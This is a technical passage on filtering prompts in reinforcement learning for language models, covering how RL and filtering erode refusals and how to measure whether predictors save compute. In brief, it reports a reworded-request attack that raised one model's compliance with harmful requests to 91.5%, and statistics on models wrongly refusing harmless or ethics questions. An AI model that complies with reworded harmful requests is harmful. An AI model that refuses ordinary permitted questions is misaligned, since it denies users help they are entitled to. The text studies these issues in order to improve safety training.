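Training models to imitate examples damaged safety far more than reinforcement learning did. Across six runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the rate of harmful answers fell in the two that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most harmful requests, and rose in the other four. It rose most in the model that was safest before training, which gave 57 more harmful answers to 1,418 requests. The two falls were large enough to lower the average across all six runs by 3.2 points, and Cho and colleagues conclude from that average that RLVR preserves safety.

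These runs trained on a single subject, so they resemble the extreme case in which a filter removes every safety prompt. Instruction-tuned models lost between 0.6 and 4.0 points. The recipe used early stopping, so longer training could lead to larger drops.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little change in safety. For a given prompt, KL-regularised training makes each kind of response more or less likely according to how often it succeeds. If successful and unsuccessful responses are equally safe, average safety stays the same. This assumes that training finds the ideal policy for every prompt. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can also change refusals.

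Latif and colleagues measured safety at each stage of *Olmo 3*'s training. The two benchmarks in the table, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, consist of harmful requests, and lower rates indicate a safer model.

| 7B model | SORRY-Bench, after imitation | SORRY-Bench, after RL | AILuminate, after imitation | AILuminate, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think | 8.9% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

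DPO came between these two stages and raised the unsafe rate in both models, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Think model improved on SORRY-Bench even though its developers had filtered out the easiest prompts before RL. Such a filter therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but there is no unfiltered run to compare this one with.

Other behaviours may change more than refusals do. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. Reasoning models trained with GRPO-style methods agreed with stereotypes in 14.4% of responses, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. They refused 15.8% of ordinary ethics questions, compared with 0.5%. They were also less likely to decline questions about events after their training data ended (16.7% compared with 24.5%), which is relevant to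 honesty. The models differ in more than their RL training, so these figures are weaker evidence about RL than Cho and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons.

Training on a narrow set of prompts can also weaken ordinary skills. Chen, Aida and colleagues filtered prompts by reward variance, then ran RL only on converting documents to structured data. The model's score for answering questions about documents fell from 0.844 to 0.825 with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and to 0.813 with another algorithm that had one. The two runs differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a KL penalty applied to one kind of prompt may not protect behaviour on another.

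### Very hard prompts and loss of variety

A filter also drops prompts that the policy always fails, which are the most dangerous ones in safety training. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful requests with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, so those groups gave no training signal.

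Continuing to train on such prompts doesn't necessarily help. Some recipes add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more responses. If every response within reach is unsafe, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are the only terms left, and the best policy under them gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(response)^α, where α = λ_KL/(λ_KL + λ_H)

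Here λ_KL and λ_H are the strengths of the penalty and the bonus. Suppose the reference model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the two strengths are equal, α is 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The policy's answers are more varied but just as unsafe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw this in training, where unsafe answers to difficult requests remained common and became more diverse. Dropping the prompts would avoid this side effect but leave the policy unsafe on them.

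Filtering can improve coverage as well as reduce it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training on some problems can make a model worse at others, and that RLVR concentrates on problems the model already solves often. After training, the model may solve fewer problems than before when given many attempts at each. The paper's remedy is a filter that keeps only problems with low success rates.

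*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) found similar losses in models that write proofs. During training, some problems became solvable, while others that were about as hard at the start became unsolvable with the same number of attempts. A KL penalty helped preserve variety.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) notes another risk: difficulty-based methods often select redundant examples from a small part of the data. Rare topics are probably most at risk, although the evidence here doesn't measure this directly. If a filter keeps a random 5% of the pool, a topic with 20 prompts has about a 36% chance of disappearing completely, and any bias against that topic raises the chance.

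### Learning from silent groups

Another way to avoid losing these prompts is to give silent groups a training signal. *EP-GRPO* describes two such methods. RL-ZVP computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, even when all the rewards are equal. RE-GRPO stores difficult failures for reuse.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for variety, so that equally correct or equally wrong responses no longer receive the same reward. But under standard GRPO, even a tiny variety reward produces full-sized advantages, so if all eight responses are harmful, the update favours the most unusual harmful ones.

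In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that general methods for restoring missing advantages didn't improve safety. They averaged the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests on a fourth, so lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO scored 15.5%, and three of these methods scored between 16.1% and 16.5%. Training on safe example answers before GRPO lowered the average to 12.5%.

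The paper's own system, Beacon, trains on a safe example answer to each harmful request alongside GRPO, and it scored 1.9%. An example answer works where GRPO fails because it gives the policy a safe response to learn from. Adding the example answers to a simpler version of the system raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful requests from 24% to 50%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 10.2% to 14.4%. Rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts and applying an extra KL penalty only to them cut wrongful refusals to 1.2%.

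Latif and colleagues instead add a safety instruction during training and remove it for testing. With the instruction, the model gives some safe responses to prompts that would otherwise produce only unsafe ones. For example, if the instruction raises the safe rate from 1% to 30%, U rises from 0.077 to 0.942.

They combined this with a method that adds random noise to 30 copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that score best. The method compares whole models, so a prompt can contribute even if each copy responds to it consistently. Unsafe responses from VibeThinker-3B fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while GRPO with the same instruction and reward lowered them only to 15.2%. The two methods used different training prompts and compute budgets, and each was run only once, so this doesn't show which method is better.

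### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedies change how often the system draws safety prompts. The table shows three of them applied to the invented pool. The last column assumes that the refusal rate has fallen to 90% while the selector still uses its old estimates.

| Sampling rule | Harmful requests per batch of 512 | Mixed groups at 99.5% refusal | Mixed groups at 90% refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
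| In proportion to U | 8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Minimum weight of 0.05 | 10 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 10% of prompts drawn at random | 18 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 20% of the batch reserved for harmful requests | 102 | 4 | 58 |

A minimum weight, such as the one in TrajVal, gives every prompt some chance of selection but hardly changes the mix. Choosing 10% of prompts at random helps more and also covers categories that the developer hasn't thought to label. Only a fixed quota restores the original share. It results in about 98 silent groups per step, or 19% of all rollouts. Their share of compute may be lower, because refusals are often much shorter than mathematical reasoning.

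Ramesh and colleagues tested a different kind of quota, which sets a target for each task. Their system discards silent groups and keeps generating until every task reaches its target or the budget runs out. It also gives more weight to tasks with low or slowly improving rewards. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, the quotas and weights together raised accuracy on the weakest task 12.6 points above the level reached with dynamic sampling. In a test with nine tasks, the setting that most helped the weakest task lowered average accuracy.

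A quota on mixed groups would waste compute on well-learned refusals. At a refusal rate of 99.5%, finding 102 mixed groups would take about 2,600 groups, or 21,000 responses, per step. For these prompts, the quota should apply to the number of prompts drawn, whether or not their groups are silent.

Training a separate predictor for each category addresses stale estimates. A predictor trained mostly on mathematics may learn little about refusals. If it is trained on safety results instead, then when several harmful requests fail, it can raise its estimate of U for all of them. A separate predictor doesn't guarantee safety prompts a larger share of the batch, so it works best with a quota. If a small category has too few results to train a predictor, a running average for that category is a reasonable substitute.

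Replaying solved prompts in GRPO has little effect beyond any KL penalty while the policy still solves them. Training the policy to imitate stored good responses always gives a training signal, which grows as those responses become less likely under the policy. Chen, Aida and colleagues found that mixing old tasks into imitation training recovered about half of the lost performance on document questions, raising the score from 0.826 to 0.844, against an original score of 0.863. For safety, the replayed examples should include helpful answers to harmless requests, because Beacon's safe example answers increased wrongful refusals when used without other safeguards.

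Another option is to make safety training more durable before other training begins. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts with a method designed to preserve the reward through later changes. During later fine-tuning on general instructions, these models kept more of their safety reward than models trained with GRPO. This benefit has not yet been tested during filtered RL.

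None of these remedies replaces regular safety tests on prompts that the filter never touches. Suppose the developer samples one response to each of 500 harmful requests every 50 steps, which adds about 0.2% to the number of responses generated. At a refusal rate of 99.5%, each test should find two or three harmful answers. An alarm triggered by seven or more would go off by chance in about 1.4% of tests and would detect a drop in the refusal rate to 98% about 87% of the time.

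The test prompts should vary in wording, because refusals can depend heavily on phrasing. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original harmful requests but 91.5% when they used the most effective rewording. They also found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points without any change to the weights, so the tests should use the same mode as the finished product. To cover the other behaviours at risk, the tests could include harmless requests that sound dangerous, questions the model can't answer and prompts in less common languages.

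Kini and colleagues also recommend measuring how far the policy has drifted from the instruction-tuned model on such prompts. Large drift is a useful warning but doesn't show whether behaviour has got worse. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, their GRPO and distilled models had drifted by similar amounts (346 and 357), but average toxicity was 31% for the GRPO models and 20% for the distilled ones. If a behavioural test shows a decline, the developer can discard the old estimates for that category and raise its quota. Reworded requests that the policy sometimes answers are especially useful to train on, because they are more likely to give mixed groups.

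## Testing whether a predictor saves compute and improves the model

Safety tests can show that a filter has done harm, but not that it was worth using. A developer also needs to know whether the predictor is accurate, whether it saves more compute than it uses, and whether the trained model is better. It makes sense to check these in that order because the later tests need much more compute. Checking accuracy takes a few thousand rollouts and measuring the net compute saving takes a short timed run, but comparing trained models can take dozens of full training runs.

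### Accuracy against fresh rollouts

To check accuracy, the developer draws a few hundred prompts at random from the whole pool, records the predictions, and has the current policy attempt each prompt several times. These rollouts must be new, because a predictor looks too accurate on results it has already learned from. The developer samples from the whole pool because testing only the prompts the predictor selected would miss any useful ones it rejected.

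Measured pass rates also contain chance error. For a true pass rate p measured with n rollouts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.18 when p is 0.5 and n is eight. A policy that solves a prompt half the time will get exactly four of eight rollouts correct only 27% of the time.

This noise makes every predictor look worse than it is, but the developer can estimate by how much. If q is the prediction and p̂ is the measured pass rate, the expected squared error is

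E[(q − p̂)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The term (q − p)² is the predictor's real error, and p(1 − p)/n is noise. On average, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) equals the noise term, so the developer can compute it for every prompt and subtract its mean from the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.061 and the estimated noise is 0.021, the real error is 0.040, so predictions are typically off by 0.2. If the true pass rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 for every prompt would give a real error of 0.083, so this predictor explains about half of the variation in pass rates.

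The developer should also measure how well the predictor ranks prompts inside the useful band, where it can be much weaker, as ThinkPrior's small model was. Noise also matters more there. The table shows the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, assuming evenly spread pass rates and a band from 0.18 to 0.82.

| Rollouts per prompt | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Limit over the whole pool | Limit inside the band |
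|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Thirty-two rollouts per prompt are enough for most purposes. The developer should use separate rollouts to decide which prompts belong in the band. Otherwise, the same lucky or unlucky results would affect both the choice of prompts and their measured pass rates.

A more practical test is to compare the share of mixed groups among the prompts the predictor selects with the share in a random sample from the same pool. With 200 prompts in each sample, the difference has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an improvement of ten points or more is fairly easy to detect.

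### What the predictor costs

The total compute for a predictor includes the rollouts that supply its labels, its training, scoring, and any rollouts that the system generates and then discards. Scoring can take a lot of compute even when each prediction is short. *DARE* tests one method in which the policy rates its own chance of success on every prompt in the pool at every step. With 35,512 prompts and up to 32 tokens per rating, this could take 1.1 million tokens per step, about the same as 1,800 responses of the length that the trained models wrote on MATH-500.

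GPU-hours are the best unit for the total. Counting responses can be misleading because the selected prompts may lead to longer responses, as they did with GPS. Cutting rollouts also shortens only the generation part of each step. If generation takes 70% of the time, 10% fewer rollouts shorten the step by about 7%. Gholipour and colleagues found no quantified saving in wall-clock time for 12 of the 17 prompt-filtering methods they compared.

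ThinkPrior's results contain enough detail to work through an example. Sha and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with and without ThinkPrior's ranking of the candidates. Each run generated 8,256 responses on average without the ranking and 7,381 with it, a saving of 875. To produce the ranking, a 3-billion-parameter model had first written 4,000 responses. The method breaks even when

C/J < ΔR × c

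where C is the cost of those 4,000 responses, J is the number of runs that share them, ΔR is the number of policy responses saved per run, and c is the cost of one policy response.

If the compute needed for a response is proportional to the number of parameters, each response from the 3B model takes 3/7 as much compute as one from the 7B policy. The 4,000 responses then take as much compute as 1,714 policy responses. ThinkPrior saves 875 policy responses per run, so it makes up for the compute used in preparation after about two runs (1,714/875 = 1.96). At the measured speed of 0.817 seconds per policy response, preparation takes about 23 minutes of GPU time and each run saves about 12 minutes.

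This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only three runs with ThinkPrior, which generated 7,040, 7,232 and 7,872 responses, and three without it, which generated 8,128, 8,192 and 8,448. The closest pair differs by only 256 responses, and with that saving ThinkPrior would take almost seven runs to break even. A better procedure for filling batches could increase the saving. ThinkPrior cut the number of responses in silent groups by 1,194, but it also produced 320 more responses in mixed groups that didn't fit in the batch.

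Whether ThinkPrior saves compute also depends on the size of the pool. Generating sixteen responses from the 3B model takes about as much compute as generating seven from the policy, so preparation takes almost as much as generating one group of eight policy responses for every prompt in the pool. If ThinkPrior always saved 10.6% of rollouts, it would recover that compute once the policy had generated about eight groups per prompt, counted over all runs. Large runs often go through their data only a few times, so on a large pool the method could use more compute than it saves unless several runs share the results.

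If the number of rollouts per step is fixed, as in ThinkPrior's main experiments, choosing better prompts doesn't reduce generation per step. It can save compute only by making the model learn faster, and the developer has to train models to measure that.

### A comparison with 12 seeds

The largest controlled comparison described here found no clear benefit from selecting data. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 prompts, split equally among mathematics, logic and science. They tested 13 configurations, each with the same 12 random seeds, for a total of 156 runs. Each run lasted 300 steps, with five rollouts per prompt. The final score averages results from 12 benchmarks, with equal weight for each subject.

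Plain GRPO with uniform sampling raised the score by 7.76 points, from 42.01 to 49.77, so the model had plenty of room to learn. The table shows how far above or below uniform sampling each method scored.

| What the update uses | Difference from uniform sampling | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with two or three of five responses correct | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| The half of each group with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
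| The half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| The three responses per group with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| All responses, with four different weightings | −0.86 to −0.02 | All four include zero |

All of these methods act after generation, so they test whether targeting certain responses improves learning, not whether a predictor can save rollouts. None of them refills the batch. The method in the first row discards groups with one or four correct responses, even though they contain a training signal, so its updates are smaller. It still scored about the same as uniform sampling. This is mildly encouraging for prediction, because skipping such groups in advance might save their rollouts without losing much accuracy. But the filter used the actual rewards, which are unavailable before generation.

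Three other configurations act before generation by changing how often the system draws prompts from each subject. They scored 0.16 to 0.61 points above a control with a fixed equal mixture of subjects, and all three intervals include zero. This control appears to use the same settings as the uniform sampling control, but it scored 49.00, which is 0.77 points lower. That difference is larger than any of the three gains.

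The results don't prove that selection has no effect. The interval for the difficulty filter allows for a true gain of 0.8 points, about the size of the smaller gain that Singh and colleagues found by targeting a pass rate of one half. The spread between seeds for that filter shows how precise a comparison of this kind can be:

| Matched seeds | 95% interval around the measured difference |
|---|---|
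| 3 | ±2.9 points |
| 6 | ±1.2 points |
| 12 | ±0.7 points |
| 24 | ±0.5 points |
| 48 | ±0.3 points |

Many papers on prompt selection report gains of one or two points from three runs or fewer. In the first three seeds of Liang and colleagues' experiment, selecting the responses with the largest advantages scored best of the four selection methods, but over all 12 seeds it scored lower than uniform sampling.

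Dynamic sampling averaged 60.5% accuracy both with and without ThinkPrior, but the variation among the three runs of each gives an interval of about ±3.8 points for the difference. ThinkPrior's reduction in rollouts could therefore have come with a loss of accuracy that the experiment was too small to detect.

### The choice of benchmarks

The best method can also depend on which benchmarks the developer uses. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model twice, once by the balanced average of 12 benchmarks and once by an average of five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33, and two methods that led on the mathematics-heavy average did not lead on the balanced one.

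The correlation of −0.33 suggests that results in mathematics are a poor guide to results in other subjects. For example, one weighting method had the highest average in logic and the lowest in science. But with only nine configurations and three seeds for each, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance between unrelated rankings, so it doesn't show that doing well in mathematics makes a method worse overall. Leaving out any single benchmark from the balanced set changed the ranking much less, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98, so covering every subject matters more than the exact list of tests.

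Most of the predictors in earlier sections have been tested mainly or only on mathematics, so their gains may not apply to models trained for general use.

### Faster training with similar final accuracy

*DARE* compared methods of choosing training prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that selection sped up training but changed final accuracy only slightly. Most of the methods aimed for a pass rate of 0.5. On MATH-500, random selection scored 67.4%, and the six methods that estimated difficulty scored between 67.9% and 69.8%. With 500 problems, a score near 68% has a standard error of about two points, not counting variation between training runs.

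Better estimates didn't reliably produce better models. The policy's ratings of its own chance of success were barely more accurate than random guesses (average error 0.369 versus 0.372). But the model trained with those ratings reached 69.8%, tying for the best score with the model trained with the most accurate estimates. So an accuracy test can rule out a predictor but can't show that it will improve the model.

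The speed gains are also hard to interpret. On a 7-billion-parameter model, random selection took 122 steps to reach 75% on MATH-500, three competing methods took 52, and *DARE*'s full system took 14, making it 8.7 times faster than random selection. But average accuracy over the whole run differed much less, at 73.2% for *DARE*, between 72.8% and 73.3% for the three competing methods, and 72.2% for random selection. When accuracy changes slowly, one lucky test result can make a method appear to reach a target much sooner, but it has less effect on an average over the whole run.

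The methods also used different amounts of generation per step. Random selection and several others took half of each batch from stored rollouts, while two methods based on past results used only new ones. Comparing them by steps therefore doesn't show which method needs the least compute.

### Large gains in RAGEN-2

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger improvements from filtering prompts by reward variance. The researchers trained models to act over several turns in games and other tasks. At each training step, the policy generates several attempts at each prompt. The filter ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance.

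In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. MetaMathQA is a set of math questions. Most runs used a 3-billion-parameter model and one of four training algorithms. PPO is an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a separate trained model. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each entry in the table gives the highest success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it.

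| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the balance between rewards and regularisation. A prompt with little reward variance gives a weak reward signal, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still act at full strength. After many such updates, the policy's reasoning drifts towards generic text that would fit almost any input. Dropping those prompts removes updates driven mostly by regularisation. This explanation fits the smaller gains with DAPO, which already discards groups with no reward variance.

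A more direct experiment supports the role of variance. Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained separate models on quarters of them. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1%, and the one trained on the lowest reached 11.0%. Both models trained on the same number of prompts, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't include a random quarter.

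The size of the gain is much less certain. With apparently the same settings, the unfiltered success rate on Sokoban is 12.9%, 15.6% or 17% in different parts of the paper, and the filter's gain ranges from 8 to about 20 points. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds. In one comparison, the unfiltered run later collapsed to a success rate below 1%. Reporting the highest score hides such a collapse, so the filter's advantage at the end of training could be larger than the table shows.

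Like the selectors in *DataFlex-RL*, this filter acts after generation, so the policy still generated every rollout. The filter shortened each step by 26% to 41% because fewer groups entered the update.

### Why the results disagree

The stability of the baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. In *DataFlex-RL*, plain GRPO trained reliably and gave a large improvement, leaving little room for selection to add more. In *RAGEN-2*, unfiltered training was unstable, so a filter that prevented collapse could produce a large gain. If a baseline collapses, a lower learning rate or different regularisation is also worth trying, since either might prevent the collapse without selection.

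Whether filtering helps also depends on the pool of prompts. On Sokoban, the model failed most of the time, and some prompts had almost no reward variance while others had a great deal. Wang and colleagues measure this contrast by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by the mean variance. The ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban experiments where filtering helped, but only 0.33 in a FrozenLake experiment where filtering lowered the success rate by five points. Three experiments aren't enough to establish a threshold, but computing the ratio takes only one batch of rollouts. Singh and colleagues similarly found that selection helped mainly when the candidates were too hard for the policy.

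These differences are harder to judge when there are few seeds. Sha and colleagues trained three models on a pool of 1,200 problems without the small model's results. Two reached 58.8% and 62.0% on MATH-500, but the third fell to 2.4%, which brought the average down to 41.1%. ThinkPrior averaged 59.6%, so it appears to add 18.5 points, but the two runs that did not collapse averaged slightly more, at 60.4%. The collapsed model was still solving about 75% of its training problems at the time, so the collapse was not visible in the training reward.

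A method's measured benefit can shrink or grow with training length. A method that mainly speeds up learning looks best in a short run, and its advantage shrinks as the baseline catches up, as Singh and colleagues found when they doubled the training length. The benefit of preventing collapse may appear only in a long run. When Sha and colleagues extended training to 300 steps, two of the six runs without the small model ended below 5% accuracy, while none of the six ThinkPrior runs did. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

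### A minimal test

The design below separates the benefit of prediction from other influences on the result. It is for a predictor that has already passed the checks on accuracy and compute use.

1. Before filtering, set aside 1,000 prompts at random from the pool, along with any near-copies, and never train on them.
2. Decide on the compute budget, the benchmarks and their weights, the final measurement, and the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable.
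3. Train models with uniform sampling, dynamic sampling and the predictor, using the same 12 seeds for each.
4. Give every method the same total compute, including the cost of the predictor.
5. Test the models at several points during training, and report the average difference between methods with its confidence interval.

Giving uniform sampling equal compute can greatly change the comparison. In ThinkPrior's main experiments, each run generated 3,840 policy responses in 60 steps. The small model's 4,000 responses took about as much compute as 1,714 more policy responses. Uniform sampling should therefore get about 87 steps instead of 60 if only one run uses the small model's responses, or about 63 if ten runs share them. The developer should also tune each method with equal effort, since doubling plain GRPO's learning rate worked as well as selection in one of Singh and colleagues' experiments.

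Gholipour and colleagues recommend a control that removes the same amount of work at random. If the system refills each batch after skipping prompts, uniform sampling is already that control. A selector that keeps returning to a small set of prompts needs a control that trains on a random set of the same size and repeats it as often. Without it, the developer can't separate the effect of choosing good prompts from the effect of repetition.

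They also recommend plotting the compute needed to reach each level of quality instead of reporting a single speedup. A method may need less compute than another to reach a low target but more to reach a high one. Averaging the curves over all seeds makes it less likely that one lucky test result decides the comparison.

The benchmarks should cover every subject in the training data, as well as the safety behaviours that filtering might weaken. The 1,000 held-out prompts measure how well the policy does on the original mix of prompts. Success on the selected prompts doesn't measure this, because filtering changes the mix. With four rollouts for each held-out prompt, the difference between two similar models' success rates has a standard error of about one percentage point. The same rollouts can show whether the predictor's estimates have drifted and whether the policy has started to fail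 prompts it used to solve.

Testing three methods with 12 seeds each takes 36 runs, which is feasible only for a fairly small model, and the result may not carry over to a larger one. In *DataFlex-RL*, the difficulty filter scored 0.8 points below uniform sampling at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but 1.2 points above it at 14 billion, with three seeds at each size. A developer training a much larger model could use the small-scale test to reject poor predictors, then run the remaining one alongside uniform sampling for as long as the budget allows.

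If the aim is to save compute, the predictor doesn't have to improve accuracy, but the test must be able to rule out an unacceptable loss. If the developer would accept a loss of up to 0.5 points, 12 seeds would be too few, because even with a measured difference of zero, the interval would include a loss of 0.7 points. With about 24 seeds, the largest loss in the interval would be 0.5 points.
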